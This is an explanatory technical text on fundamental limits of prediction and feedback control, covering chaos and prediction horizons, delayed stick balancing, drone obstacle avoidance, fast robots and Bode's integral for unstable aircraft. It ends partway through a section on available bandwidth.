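# Limits on prediction and control, and what they mean for an agent acting in the physical world

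## Prediction, feedback and what makes a limit fundamental

Control theory studies how to make a system behave as wanted by measuring it and acting on it. Engineers use it to design autopilots, thermostats and power grids. Dynamical systems theory, a branch of mathematics, describes how systems change over time under fixed rules. Both fields contain proofs that certain goals are impossible. Some proofs show that forecasts lose their accuracy after a certain time, and others show that no controller, however well designed, can hold certain machines steadier than a certain amount. These proofs bear on what any agent (anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, such as a pilot or a computer program) can achieve in the physical world. They also figure in a dispute over how much a machine far more intelligent than a human could do.

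### State, deviation and exponential growth

The state of a system is the set of numbers that fully describe its condition at one moment. For a stick balanced on a fingertip, the state includes the stick's angle and the speed at which it is tipping. A photograph shows the angle but not the speed, so it does not give the full state.

A deviation is the difference between the actual state and the desired one, and a forecast error is the difference between the actual state and the predicted one. The same mathematics describes both as long as they are small.

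Small deviations usually produce effects in proportion to their size. Gravity tips a stick that leans by two degrees about twice as strongly as a stick that leans by one. In the simplest case the deviation x increases at a rate proportional to x itself:

dx/dt = p·x, which gives x(t) = x(0)·e^(pt).

The number p is the deviation's growth rate per unit of time. If p is positive, the system is unstable, and small deviations from the desired state double every 0.69/p units of time unless something corrects them. Engineers call such a p an unstable pole. If p is negative, the deviation dies away by itself, as it does for a hanging pendulum slowed by air resistance. Thinking in steps is often easier, and in one step of length h the deviation is multiplied by the growth factor a = e^(ph). A real stick has one component of motion that grows and another that shrinks, but the growing one soon dominates.

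### The prediction horizon

Suppose that a forecaster measures the state of such a system with an initial error δ, and that the user of the forecast can tolerate an error of up to Δ. The forecast remains useful until the time T at which the error reaches the tolerance:

δ·e^(pT) = Δ, and so T = (1/p)·ln(Δ/δ).

If errors in a system double every day, their growth rate p is ln 2 ≈ 0.69 per day. If a user can tolerate an error 1,000 times the initial one, the prediction horizon T is ln 1,000 / ln 2, or about 10 days. An instrument ten times more accurate adds only ln 10 / ln 2, or about 3.3 days. To reach 30 days, the forecaster needs to make the initial error about a million times smaller.

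The growth rate p has a much stronger effect, since halving it doubles the horizon. But a forecaster usually cannot change p, because it is a property of the system rather than of the instruments.

### Chaos, randomness and simple instability

In the example, p was a constant. In many systems the growth of errors depends on the system's current state, so a forecaster needs an average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) illustrates this with an error that is multiplied by 4, 3, 1/3, 4 and 2 in five successive steps. The error grows 32-fold, a geometric average of 2 per step, even though it shrinks in the third step.

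The Lyapunov exponent, λ, is this kind of average over an endless run. For two states that start a tiny distance apart, it is the logarithm of the ratio of their final distance to their initial distance, divided by the elapsed time t, as t becomes very long. The initial distance must be so small that the two motions remain close throughout. A system with several state numbers has several such exponents, and the largest dominates because almost any small error has some component in the direction that grows fastest. *Predictability*, by Boffetta, Cencini and colleagues, derives the horizon formula for chaotic systems with λ in place of p. *Relationship between the predictability limit and initial error in chaotic systems*, by Li and Ding (2011), reports computations on two standard chaotic models, one of them Edward Lorenz's three-equation model of a heated fluid. In both, the horizon changes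 linearly with the logarithm of the initial error.

A positive growth rate does not by itself make motion chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step. Starting from 0.5, the number passes 6,000 within a hundred steps and keeps growing. Any initial error also grows exponentially, yet nobody would call the motion chaotic. The Encyclopedia takes another example, a cone balanced on its tip, from the mathematician Henri Poincaré. The slightest push decides which way the cone falls, but nothing complicated happens after that. Chaos also requires the motion to stay within bounds. The dynamics repeatedly stretch small differences apart and fold the motion back into the same region, without settling into a repeating cycle. Mathematicians and scientists have not agreed on an exact definition of chaos, but most definitions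 in use combine these features in some form.

Because of the folding, a forecast error in a chaotic system levels off at about the size of the region in which the system moves. After the horizon has passed, a forecaster who knows that region can still give the range of possible states, and often how frequently each occurs, which is not possible with the runaway number.

Chaotic systems differ from random ones because they are deterministic, meaning the same state always leads to the same future. A more precise measurement of the state therefore always lets us predict a chaotic system further ahead, though not by much. *Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* (Cecconi, Falcioni and Vulpiani) describes this difference in terms of information. An observer who records a chaotic motion in ever finer detail gains new information at a rate that stays below a fixed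 limit. For a random system with continuous states, the rate has no such limit, because each finer record reveals more that the past did not determine.

The horizon formula gives a first estimate, but real errors depart from it in several ways. Kennel and five co-authors point out that local growth rates vary widely along a chaotic motion and that errors eventually level off, so growth may not look exponential over short or long times. Large errors also tend to grow more slowly than tiny ones. *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* allows for this with a separate growth rate for each size of error, calculated from the average time an error of that size takes to grow by a chosen factor. This generally gives a longer horizon than the simple formula. But if the smallest errors grow fastest, each improvement in measurement extends the horizon by less than the last,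 and in the atmosphere the horizon may stay finite however small the initial error becomes.

A chaotic system is predictable for a limited time, and whether that is long enough depends on what the forecast is for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable, using the evening weather forecast as evidence, and this is fair within that time limit.

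### The feedback loop

An agent that can act does not always need to predict as far ahead as a forecaster does. Someone balancing a stick has no idea which way it will be leaning in a minute, but can keep it up by noticing when it tips and moving their hand.

This is feedback: choosing each action from measurements of what has happened so far. A feedback loop has the following parts.

- The system is the thing to control. Engineers often call it the plant or the process.
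- A sensor measures some part of the state. It adds measurement noise, a random error in what the controller receives.
- The controller chooses an action from the measurements. It may be a person, a circuit, a program or a network of molecules.
- An actuator, such as a motor, a valve or a muscle, carries out the action.
- Disturbances push the state from outside. The slope of a road, for example, disturbs the speed of a car.
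- A delay τ passes between an event and the moment when the response to it takes effect.

The loop works without a long forecast because each correction cancels the effect of the old deviation. Suppose the deviation x is multiplied by a at every step, the controller adds a correction u, and the outside world adds a disturbance d. The next deviation is then a·x + u + d. The sensor reports x + n, where n is the noise. If the controller chooses u = −a·(x + n), the a·x terms cancel, and the next deviation is d − a·n, which depends only on the latest disturbance and the latest measurement error.

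Suppose a is 2 and neither the noise nor the disturbance ever exceeds 1 millimetre. The deviation then never exceeds 3 millimetres, however many steps pass. Without correction, a deviation of 1 millimetre would grow to more than a metre in ten steps, even with no disturbance. The controller predicts only one step ahead, using a new measurement each time.

An observer who wants to keep track of a chaotic system needs a continuing supply of measurements, and Cecconi and colleagues show how much information they must provide. Whenever the error reaches the tolerance Δ, the observer measures again and brings it back down to δ. That takes log₂(Δ/δ) bits once per prediction horizon. Dividing the number of bits by the length of the horizon gives λ/ln 2 bits per unit of time, which depends on neither Δ nor δ. For a system with one expanding direction in which errors double daily, the observer needs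 one bit a day. The observer can collect ten bits every ten days, or fewer bits more often.

Feedback also has drawbacks. *Feedback Fundamentals* (Åström, 2020), a set of lectures by a control engineer at Lund University, lists two: feedback can cause instability, and it feeds measurement noise into the system. Instability occurs when corrections are too strong or arrive too late, so that each one pushes the system further past the wanted state than the last. The calculation above shows the effect of noise, which enters the motion multiplied by a.

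### Three kinds of limit

A controller may perform badly because it is badly designed, so showing that no controller could do better requires a proof that covers every possible design, including those nobody has thought of. To obtain such proofs, Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin (1997), in *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control*, divide the feedback loop into the system, which is known, and the controller, which can be chosen freely, and look for bounds that depend only on the system. Claude Shannon's theorem on communication, which they cite as a model, similarly gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry messages reliably, whatever code the sender uses.

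A limit is fundamental, in the strict sense, if it holds for every possible controller or predictor, given the physical system, its sensors and its actuators. Delay is the simplest example. A deviation that grows at rate p increases by a factor of e^(pτ) during a delay τ, and no controller can prevent growth that happens before its response arrives. Seron and colleagues give an example from estimation, in which a cart carries an upright pendulum and the only sensor measures the cart's position. The cart's motion reveals the pendulum's angle in principle, but for the pendulum they analyse, relative errors of about 1% at the input become errors of about 50% in the estimated angle, whatever method of estimation is used.

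Other limits hold only for one type of controller. Åström compares types on a process that responds after a delay of one time unit and then takes about one more to approach its new value. An integral controller acts on the accumulated past error, and a proportional controller acts on the present error. For the same safety margin against oscillation (a phase margin of 45 degrees), his conditions give a top working frequency of about 0.4 radians per time unit for the integral controller and about 1.4 for the proportional one. An engineer who had tried only integral control might mistake 0.4 for a limit set by the process itself.

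It is not always obvious which kind of limit a theorem describes. Seron and colleagues prove that when an unstable system is commanded to move to a new value, its output must overshoot that value. In any stable loop, the sum of the error (command minus output) over time, weighted by e^(−pt), must be zero, where p is the system's growth rate. The error starts out positive, so it must later become negative, which means the output has overshot. The minimum overshoot is larger in slower loops. With a growth rate of 1 per second and a rise time of one second, it is at least as large as the commanded move. This holds for every linear controller that acts only on the error. Åström explains that a controller that receives the command and the measurement separately can shape its response to commands independently of its response to disturbances, and the proof does not apply to such a controller. Some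 devices cannot use one because, as in a disk drive, only the error can be measured.

The third kind of limit comes from present equipment. Åström's example is the motor that moves the head of a hard disk. The motor's current is at most half an ampere, which limits the head's acceleration to 500 metres per second squared, and its 5-volt supply limits the speed to 2.5 metres per second. Someone who has to use that drive cannot exceed these limits, but a stronger motor and a larger power supply would raise them.

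A design can also appear to overcome a fundamental limit without doing so. Åström describes a controller whose formula exactly cancels the unstable term in the system's formula. The system responds smoothly to commands. But the controller produces no lasting response to a signal that grows at exactly the system's own rate, so a small constant push on the system causes a deviation that the controller does not correct. After five time units, the deviation is about 74 times the size of the push. Testing only the response to commands would not reveal this problem.

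### How an agent can escape a bound

Every bound rests on assumed conditions, and an agent that cannot beat the bound may still be able to change those conditions. Most of the results in Seron and colleagues' book hold for systems that are linear (the response is proportional to what acts on the system) and whose properties do not change with time, although later chapters relax both conditions. The results also require that the loop as a whole be stable and that effects never precede their causes, which is the only one of these conditions that nobody can change.

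Changing the sensors is often the easiest way around a limit. For the pendulum on the cart, Seron and colleagues recommend measuring the angle directly instead of refining the estimate. Åström makes the more general point that growth rates belong to the system and change only if it is rebuilt, while delays and several other obstacles depend on where the sensors and actuators are placed.

Sometimes a problem can only be solved by rebuilding the system. Åström quotes an account of a rear-steered motorcycle that the US Department of Transportation commissioned as a safe design but nobody could ride. Any two-wheeler tends to fall over. Steering from the rear also makes it respond at first in the wrong direction, and the two effects together can make it impossible to ride. Steering from the front removes the wrong-way response, leaving the tendency to fall, which children learn to manage.

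An agent can also change the goal. A larger tolerance Δ lengthens the prediction horizon, but only logarithmically. Predicting the probability of an outcome instead of the outcome itself may help far more. Weather services run their models many times from slightly different starting states, and if it rains in 30% of the runs, they announce a 30% chance of rain. This is less informative than a definite forecast, but it is often enough for someone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

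## Balancing a stick and avoiding obstacles with delayed reactions

A person balancing a stick on a fingertip reacts to what they saw about a quarter of a second earlier, and the stick has tipped further since then. Control engineers use this task to study delay because the mathematics is short and anyone can repeat the experiment. Delay also limits how fast a drone can fly towards an obstacle it has just detected, but much less severely.

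### Why a short stick falls faster

A stick on a fingertip is an inverted pendulum, a pendulum with its weight above its pivot. When it leans by a small angle θ, gravity accelerates the lean in proportion to the angle:

d²θ/dt² = (g/l)·θ.

Here g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s², and l is the stick's effective length, which for a uniform stick is two-thirds of its real length. A massless rod of length l with a point mass at the top would fall at the same rate. The growing part of the solution is e^(pt), with growth rate p = √(g/l).

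*Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) adds a small correction. A stick that falls one way pushes the hand the other way, which speeds up the fall. For a stick of 0.1 kg and an arm of 3.25 kg, this raises the growth rate p by about 1.5%. A 1.5 m stick, which has an effective length of 1 m, then has a growth rate of about 3.2 per second, and its lean doubles every 0.22 seconds. With an effective length of 0.25 m, the growth rate is about 6.4 per second and the lean doubles every 0.11 seconds. The longer stick is easier to balance, as anyone can check with a telescopic pointer, though many people expect the opposite.

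The stick's weight makes little difference. Leong and Doyle consider a 20 kg gym bar balanced by a 70 kg person who moves their whole body. By their formula, the bar's growth rate is only about 10% higher than that of a light stick of the same length. Holding the bar up is exhausting, but that is a limit of muscle strength, not control.

### How delay amplifies errors

Leong and Doyle prove that with a delay τ, the noise amplification at the worst frequency is at least e^(pτ). Noise amplification is how many times larger the resulting motion is than the measurement noise that caused it.

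- Suppose that the stick tips away as e^(pt) and that the error in the reading happens to be exactly −e^(pt). The reading is then zero, the controller does nothing, and the stick goes on falling in just this way. For noise that grows at rate p, the motion is therefore exactly as large as the noise, and no choice of controller changes that.
- The controller responds to old readings. A signal that grows as e^(pt) was smaller by a factor of e^(pτ) at the time of the reading that now takes effect. Since the motion is as large as the present noise, the rest of the loop must multiply the old reading by e^(pτ).
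- A stable linear loop cannot amplify a growing signal more strongly than it amplifies the worst steady oscillation. This follows from a theorem of complex analysis, the maximum modulus principle. A delay shifts an oscillation in time without changing its size, so it does not help. At some frequency, then, the loop amplifies noise by at least e^(pτ).

The proof covers every linear controller that keeps the stick up. Brains and computers need not be linear, but a simple argument gives a similar bound for them. Suppose readings can be wrong by up to N. Whether the stick slowly tips left or right, the errors can cancel its deviation exactly until it reaches N, so the readings are zero in both cases. The first informed response takes effect only after a further delay τ, when an uncorrected deviation has grown to N·e^(pτ). Until then, the controller acts the same way in both cases, so it can reduce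 one deviation only by increasing the other. In at least one case, the deviation therefore reaches N·e^(pτ) or more, whatever controller is used. This bound applies to the worst possible errors, and ordinary errors usually do less harm.

The following table gives the minimum noise amplification for Leong and Doyle's two masses. They take 0.3 seconds as a typical delay for a person balancing by eye, and consider 0.2 seconds probably too fast to be realistic. The 0.02-second delay represents a fast robot.

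| Delay | Effective length 1 m | Effective length 0.25 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 s | 1.07 | 1.14 |
| 0.2 s | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| 0.3 s | 2.6 | 6.7 |
| 0.5 s | 4.9 | 24 |

At a delay of 0.3 seconds, an error of 1 cm in judging the stick's position can cause a movement of at least 2.6 cm with the long stick and at least 6.7 cm with the short one. This minimum grows exponentially with the delay, so going from 0.3 to 0.5 seconds roughly doubles it for the long stick and more than triples it for the short one. A controller can reduce the amplification at some frequencies only by increasing it at others. This tradeoff is described by a conservation law called Bode's integral, which matters even more for unstable aircraft. Leong and Doyle argue that people therefore cannot avoid swaying more when the stick becomes harder to balance.

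Most of the human delay comes from vision and conscious processing. Leong and Doyle suggest a test in which you first hold your head still and shake your hand in front of your eyes, then hold your hand still and shake your head equally fast. The hand looks blurred in the first case and much sharper in the second. Both cases use the same eye muscles, but a fast reflex driven by the balance organs controls them when your head moves, whereas following a moving hand depends on slower visual feedback.

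### Looking at the wrong part of the stick

The figures in the table apply when the person watches a point at or above the effective length, which on a uniform stick means the top third. Watching a lower point adds a second penalty.

The watched point moves sideways for two reasons: the hand moves, and the stick swings around the hand. At a height l₀ below the effective length l, these two movements can cancel. The stick then tips further and further while the hand moves away beneath it, and the watched point stands still. This hidden motion grows at the rate q = √(g/(l − l₀)). Engineers call q a right-half-plane zero. The lower the watched point, the smaller q becomes and the closer it comes to p, so that the hidden motion looks more and more like an ordinary fall. Leong and Doyle prove that the minimum noise amplification then becomes

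e^(pτ)·|(p + q)/(p − q)|.

For a stick with an effective length of 1 m, and a reaction delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum is 2.6 when the person watches the point 1 m up. It rises to about 8 when they watch a point 75 cm up, 16 at 50 cm and 40 at 25 cm. A short stick with an effective length of 25 cm, watched at that height, has a minimum of 6.7, so watching a low point on a long stick is far worse than balancing a short one. About 3 cm above the finger, q equals p and the minimum becomes infinite. That point is the common centre of mass of the arm and the stick in this model, and it does not move sideways when the stick falls freely, so a person who could see only that point could not balance the stick.

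Peripheral vision normally shows the rest of the stick, so Leong and Doyle recommend wearing a cap that blocks the view of the top when trying this. Unlike the penalty for delay, this one is easy to avoid by looking up.

### The shortest stick for one type of controller

Researchers often model human balancing with delayed proportional-derivative feedback, or PD feedback for short. The hand's acceleration is a weighted sum of two things, the stick's angle and its angular speed, both as they were a time τ ago. With the weights K and D, the equation becomes

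d²θ/dt² = p²·θ(t) − K·θ(t − τ) − D·θ′(t − τ).

Here θ′ is the angular speed. For slow motions we can replace the delayed terms with their expansions around the present moment, which gives an ordinary equation for a spring with friction:

(1 + Kτ²/2 − Dτ)·θ″ + (D − Kτ)·θ′ + (K − p²)·θ = 0.

The stick stays up only if all three brackets are positive. The correction must be stronger than gravity (K > p²), and the damping must outweigh the part that the delay takes away (D > Kτ). But D must also stay below (1 + Kτ²/2)/τ, or else the corrections overshoot. The last two conditions leave room for D only if Kτ² is less than 2, and since K is greater than p², p²τ² must be less than 2 as well. For a uniform stick of real length L, p² is 3g/(2L), and so

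L > (3/4)·g·τ².

The expansion is approximate, but this result agrees with the exact critical length in *Virtual stick balancing* (Kovacs, Milton and Insperger, 2019). The shortest stick that PD feedback can balance is 66 cm with a delay of 0.3 seconds and 39 cm with a delay of 0.23 seconds. Halving the delay reduces this minimum length to a quarter.

This limit applies only to PD controllers, while Leong and Doyle's is a general bound on how much errors must grow. At the critical length, pτ equals √2, so the general bound requires errors to grow by a factor of at least e^√2, or about 4.1. No PD controller can balance a slightly shorter stick, even with perfect sensors. Another type of controller might, if the sensors are good enough for an amplification of 4.1 or more to be tolerable. For example, Leong and Doyle's short stick, whose actual length is 37.5 cm, is well below the PD limit at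 a delay of 0.3 seconds, but the general bound requires only that errors grow at least 6.7-fold.

### Measuring the shortest stick

Kovacs and colleagues tested the law on 27 people who balanced a simulated stick. A computer calculated how the stick fell, and each person moved the stick's lower end with a mouse. They were told to watch the top. Every stick appeared 23 cm tall on the screen, whatever its simulated length.

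The researchers first measured reaction times. Subjects took 227 milliseconds on average to press a button when a light flashed, and 258 milliseconds when they had to choose between two buttons. In a third test, the stick vanished from the screen for half a second, and the first clear correction came 270 milliseconds after it reappeared. The screen, mouse signal filtering and refresh rate added another 122 milliseconds, for a total of about 390 milliseconds. The researchers then increased the delay by up to 300 milliseconds, in steps of 50. At each step, they searched for the shortest stick that the subject could keep within 20 degrees of upright for 20 seconds in at least one of five attempts.

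For 21 of the 27 people, a curve proportional to τ² accounted for more than 85% of the variation in the length of the shortest stick they could balance. Everyone needed a stick longer than (3/4)gτ², which is about 1.1 m without added delay and 3.5 m with the full 300 milliseconds added.

Kovacs and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in the subjects' perception and movements. A PD controller needs almost exact weights to balance a stick close to the critical length, but the weights can be less exact for a longer stick. With a delay of about 0.3 seconds, allowing for a 10% error in the weight on the angle raises the length of the shortest stick it can balance from about 0.7 m to 1.7 m. The researchers used each person's curve to calculate the largest error that the person could have been making. On average, this was 14% if the error concerned only the angle and 40% if it concerned only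 the angular speed.

These percentages are upper limits, and they depend on people using delayed PD feedback. The larger tolerance for errors in speed comes from the model, as Kovacs and colleagues say, so it is weak evidence about how well people perceive speed. The τ² law does not show which type of controller people use either, because Leong and Doyle's bound also gives a shortest effective length proportional to τ². If a balancer can tolerate noise amplification up to A, that length is gτ²/(ln A)². The experiment does establish that delay strongly determines which sticks people can balance.

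### Predicting across the delay

One objection is that a controller need not act on old information, because it can use a model of the stick to calculate where the stick is now from its last observation and the commands it has given since. In Kovacs and colleagues' test with the vanishing stick, some subjects moved before the stick reappeared, although they had been told not to, probably because they had guessed where it was.

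Engineers call this method predictor feedback. For the growing part x of the deviation, the calculation is

x(t) = e^(pτ)·x(t − τ) + the effect of the commands given since t − τ.

*Controlling stick balancing on a linear track* (Nagy, Milton and Insperger, 2023) shows that perfect prediction would remove the delay from the equation for the stick. The controller could then keep the stick up with any positive damping, as long as the correction for the angle was strong enough to overcome gravity. There would be no critical length, so in theory the controller could balance a stick of any length with any delay.

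But the formula multiplies both the old reading and its error by e^(pτ). This factor is the minimum that Leong and Doyle derived, and a better model of the stick cannot lower it because the growth takes place in the stick itself. For a 10 cm stick and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the factor is about 40, so an error of 1 mm in the reading becomes an error of 4 cm in the prediction. An agent can reduce the original error by using a more accurate sensor or averaging several readings, but the factor stays the same.

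Prediction also leaves out any draught that has pushed the stick since the last usable reading, and it depends on an accurate growth rate. For the stick with an effective length of 0.25 m, a growth rate that is 5% too low makes the predicted deviation about 10% too small after 0.3 seconds. Nagy and colleagues conclude that sensory errors, motor noise and imperfect models prevent people from predicting perfectly.

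They also tested whether people predict at all. Thirty-one subjects balanced a 90 cm stick hinged to a cart on a one-metre track, so they did not have to judge depth. Six had practised for 15 weeks and the others were new to the task. The researchers fitted each model to statistics of each person's motion, such as the typical size of the swings. Plain delayed feedback matched both groups better than predictor feedback, with delays of 170 to 230 milliseconds. The predictor was perfect except that it ignored very small deviations, so people may still use rough predictions. The stick was also about three times as long as the PD limit for a delay of 0.2 seconds, so the subjects had little need to predict.

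Balancing on a bare fingertip is harder because people judge movement towards and away from them poorly. According to earlier work cited by Nagy and colleagues, expert balancers do use prediction there. In *Pole balancing on the fingertip*, Debnath, Chang and colleagues (2024) modelled two novices as also using prediction, with a delay of 0.23 seconds and no response to tilts within a small range. They trained a neural network on falls simulated with this model, then on a small number of real ones. The network correctly forecast 60 to 70% of real falls up to 2.35 seconds ahead. Without correction, a small tilt of their 57 cm pole would grow more than 100,000-fold in that time, so the network cannot have simply projected the current tilt forward. It more likely recognised patterns of movement that tend to precede a loss of control.

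### How people improve without reacting faster

In Nagy and colleagues' stick-balancing experiment, practised subjects reacted about as quickly as beginners, with estimated average delays of 190 and 194 milliseconds. But the practised subjects responded to much slower tipping, from about 0.05 degrees per second compared with 0.25 for the beginners, and in the fitted model their sticks returned to upright more than twice as fast. These measurements do not support Leong and Doyle's suggestion that trained people balance better because their delays are shorter.

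In *Balancing with Vibration* (Milton, Ohira and colleagues, 2009), subjects balanced a stick while standing on a platform that vibrated 15 to 50 times a second and shook the fingertip up and down by about a tenth of a millimetre. This roughly doubled the average time before the stick fell. Their reaction delay did not get shorter, and if anything it grew slightly. The fingertip and the top of the stick moved less relative to each other, and the people whose movements shrank the most gained the most time. A platform that produced no measurable vertical vibration at the fingertip had no such effect. Without the vibration, the subjects had evidently not been balancing as well as their reaction times allowed.

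### Stopping before an obstacle

Now take a drone that flies at speed v towards a wall, which its sensors detect at a range R. During the delay τ it flies on at full speed and covers a distance vτ. It then brakes with deceleration b, which takes another v²/(2b). To stop in time it must satisfy

vτ + v²/(2b) ≤ R, which gives v ≤ b·(√(τ² + 2R/b) − τ).

With a range of 2 m and a deceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration of gravity, the top speed is 8.2 m/s for a delay of 40 milliseconds and 5.2 m/s for a delay of 250 milliseconds, which is close to a human reaction time. No controller with the same sensors and motors can stop in time from a higher speed.

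Delay hinders avoiding a wall less than it hinders balancing a short stick. The drone's distance to the wall shrinks at a steady rate during the delay, whereas the stick's lean grows exponentially. Removing the remaining 40 milliseconds of delay would raise the drone's top speed only from 8.2 to 8.9 m/s, while doubling the sensing range to 4 m would raise it to 11.9 m/s.

A drone can also swerve. Falanga, Kim and Scaramuzza (2019), in *How Fast Is Too Fast?*, studied a robot that wants to reach its destination as soon as possible, and therefore keeps its forward speed and moves sideways around the obstacle. If it needs to move sideways by a distance r and can accelerate sideways at a, it takes a time of 2√(r/a) to speed up and come to rest again. The top speed is then

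v = R/(τ + 2√(r/a)).

Falanga and colleagues used this kind of analysis to compare ordinary cameras with event cameras, in which each pixel signals a change in brightness as soon as it happens rather than at the next full image. Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *RADAR Perception for Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance onboard small-scale Quadrotor UAVs*, put the cameras' latencies into the formula, with a range of 2 m, a sideways distance of 0.8 m and an acceleration of 10 m/s². The top speed is 3.38 m/s for a single ordinary camera with a latency of 26 milliseconds, and 3.49 m/s for an event camera with a latency of 7 milliseconds, so a sensor almost four times as fast raises the top speed by only 3%. The sideways movement alone takes 0.57 seconds, which explains the small benefit at lower speeds that IEEE Spectrum's *Event camera helps drone dodge thrown objects* calls a little surprising.

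Latency matters more for agile drones. If the acceleration is 200 m/s², the sideways movement takes only 0.13 seconds, and the drone can fly at about 15 m/s with the event camera and about 13 m/s with the ordinary camera. A delay of 250 milliseconds would limit it to 5.3 m/s and remove most of the benefit of the stronger motors. A real quadrotor must also tilt before it can accelerate sideways, and *Learning High-Speed Flight in the Wild* (2021) extends the formula to include the time needed to tilt.

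Mandaokar and Rinner point out that the formula also allows too high a speed for another reason. It lets the drone finish moving sideways just as it reaches the obstacle, when the two may already have come too close. They require the drone to be clear earlier, and they also subtract the obstacle's speed from the drone's permitted speed. Their drone carried a radar and a small onboard computer. Processing one radar image took about 14 milliseconds, but the median time spent tracking the object before deciding to swerve was 61 milliseconds, and the manoeuvre itself took about a third of a second. The drone avoided thrown balls in all 20 tethered indoor flights and all 39 outdoor manoeuvres, at closing speeds of up to 14.6 m/s. Mandaokar and Rinner conclude that range, the accuracy of the obstacle's estimated speed and the drone's agility limit safe flight more than sensor latency does.

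### Robots that react faster than people

Some robots now react about ten times as fast as a person. Ace, a table tennis robot built by Sony AI, is the first robot to beat elite human players in a competitive physical sport, according to AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026). Its controller learned by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* gives the delay between seeing and acting as 20.2 milliseconds for Ace and roughly 230 milliseconds for elite players. A ball travelling at 10 m/s moves 20 cm during Ace's delay and 2.3 m, most of the length of the table, during a human player's. Human players must therefore predict much of the ball's path before they can respond to it.

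For stick balancing, the same difference in delay would reduce the PD limit from 39 cm to 3 mm if sensors and motors were perfect. In table tennis the advantage is smaller, and fast reactions evidently do not make up for a professional's other skills. *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players*, from heise online, reports that Ace won three of its five matches against elite players in April 2025 but had little success against professionals.

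Drone racing is a similar case. Pilots steer by video from a camera on the drone. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, an autonomous drone that won races against three human champions. In *On Your Own* (2025), another autonomous drone outperformed professional pilots in an arena with equipment for measuring its true position. Without such equipment to fine-tune its software, it was still competitive with a champion. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone with a single camera that won a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi in April 2025, beating three human world champions. Its top speed was 28.2 m/s. A small neural network sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second, and could take them from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds.

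At that speed the drone covered 31 cm between one camera image and the next, and a human pilot with a delay of 250 milliseconds would cover 7 m before reacting. By the formula for stopping at a wall, neither could safely fly that fast with a sensing range of a few metres. They could do it because the pilot already knew the course and the drone had a map of the gates. The drone used the map and a model of its own flight to work out where it was between images. In one flight, interference ruined 75% of the images. The drone flew more than 25 m without a usable image and passed through one gate, but hit the next.

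The map did not include other drones. In a separate race among four autonomous drones, Bahnam and colleagues' drone was more than twice as fast as the slowest and caught up with the others. It could not detect them and flew into one.

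## Flying an unstable aircraft

Some fighters and research aircraft need a computer to hold their noses steady. If the nose rises slightly, the air pushes it up further, and the deviation grows exponentially. Feedback can keep such an aircraft level, but it unavoidably makes the aircraft more sensitive to some disturbances. If the deviation grows too large, the control surfaces can no longer correct it.

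### Why engineers make aircraft unstable

The lift on an aircraft acts as if it were concentrated at one point, the centre of pressure. If this point lies behind the centre of gravity, a rising nose produces extra lift at the back, which pushes the nose down again. But the aircraft then needs a tail that presses downwards to balance it, which adds drag and weight. If the centre of pressure lies ahead of the centre of gravity, the aircraft avoids the added drag and weight, but when the nose rises, the extra lift pushes it up further.

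According to NASA (2021), the X-29, an American research aircraft with forward-swept wings, was unstable because its design avoided the drag of a downward-pressing tail. Its designers wanted it to be slightly unstable at supersonic speeds, but the centre of pressure moves forward when an aircraft slows down, so the X-29 was much more unstable at subsonic speeds.

The control engineer Gunter Stein's 1989 lecture *Respect the Unstable* uses the X-29 as its main example. In the printed version (Stein, 2003), deviations in the X-29's flight grow at a rate of up to 6 per second, which means they could double in as little as 0.12 seconds. Flying it by hand would have been like balancing a one-foot stick.

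### Bode's integral

Gusts push an aircraft at many frequencies at once, and feedback counters some frequencies better than others. The sensitivity S at a frequency ω is the effect of a disturbance with feedback divided by its effect without feedback. Feedback reduces the effect to a tenth when S is 0.1 and doubles it when S is 2. The unit of ω is radians per second, and one cycle per second is about 6.3 of these.

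Bode's integral adds up the natural logarithm of S over all frequencies. If neither the system nor the controller is unstable by itself, then

∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = 0.

Otherwise,

∫₀^∞ ln S(ω) dω = π·(p₁ + p₂ + …),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the growth rates of the unstable parts without feedback.

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them. Suppose the system is stable and feedback reduces all disturbances below 1 radian per second tenfold. This contributes −2.3 to the integral, so other frequencies must contribute +2.3. The controller could do this by amplifying disturbances tenfold between 1 and 2 radians per second, or by 26% between 1 and 11. If the system is unstable, the amplification must outweigh the reduction.

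This happens because corrections take time. When a disturbance changes slowly, the correction arrives before the disturbance has changed much and cancels most of it. At higher frequencies, the same delay is a larger fraction of a cycle, and a correction that arrives half a cycle late adds to the disturbance. The designer can add a filter that weakens the response to fast disturbances, but the filter also delays the response to slower ones, so the amplification moves to other frequencies.

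The proof applies Cauchy's theorem to ln S, where S = 1/(1 + L) and L is the response of the whole loop, from a deviation to the correction. If nothing in the loop is unstable by itself, ln S has no singularities in the half of the complex plane that represents growing signals, so the integral is zero as long as L fades quickly enough at high frequencies. If the system has a growth rate p, S must be zero for a signal e^(st) with s = p, so ln S is infinite there. Dividing S by (s − p)/(s + p) removes this zero without changing the size of S at any frequency. For large s, the divided S differs from 1 by about 2p/s, and this difference adds πp to the integral.

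*Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) shows why the fading matters with an example in which L fades only in proportion to 1/ω. The integral is then −π/2 instead of zero, so feedback reduces disturbances more than it amplifies them. Real loops fade faster at high frequencies because every sensor and motor adds to the fading.

Stein compares the designer to someone digging a ditch, who can choose where to pile the earth but cannot get rid of it.

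### Available bandwidth

Stein explains why a designer cannot, in practice, make the amplification unnoticeable by spreading it thinly over an infinite range of frequencies, although the theory allows it. To keep S only slightly above 1 over a wide range, the loop must respond in a precise way at every frequency in that range. But at high frequencies, engineers no longer know exactly how the hardware responds, because the structure bends, hydraulic fluid compresses and air takes time to flow around a moving surface.

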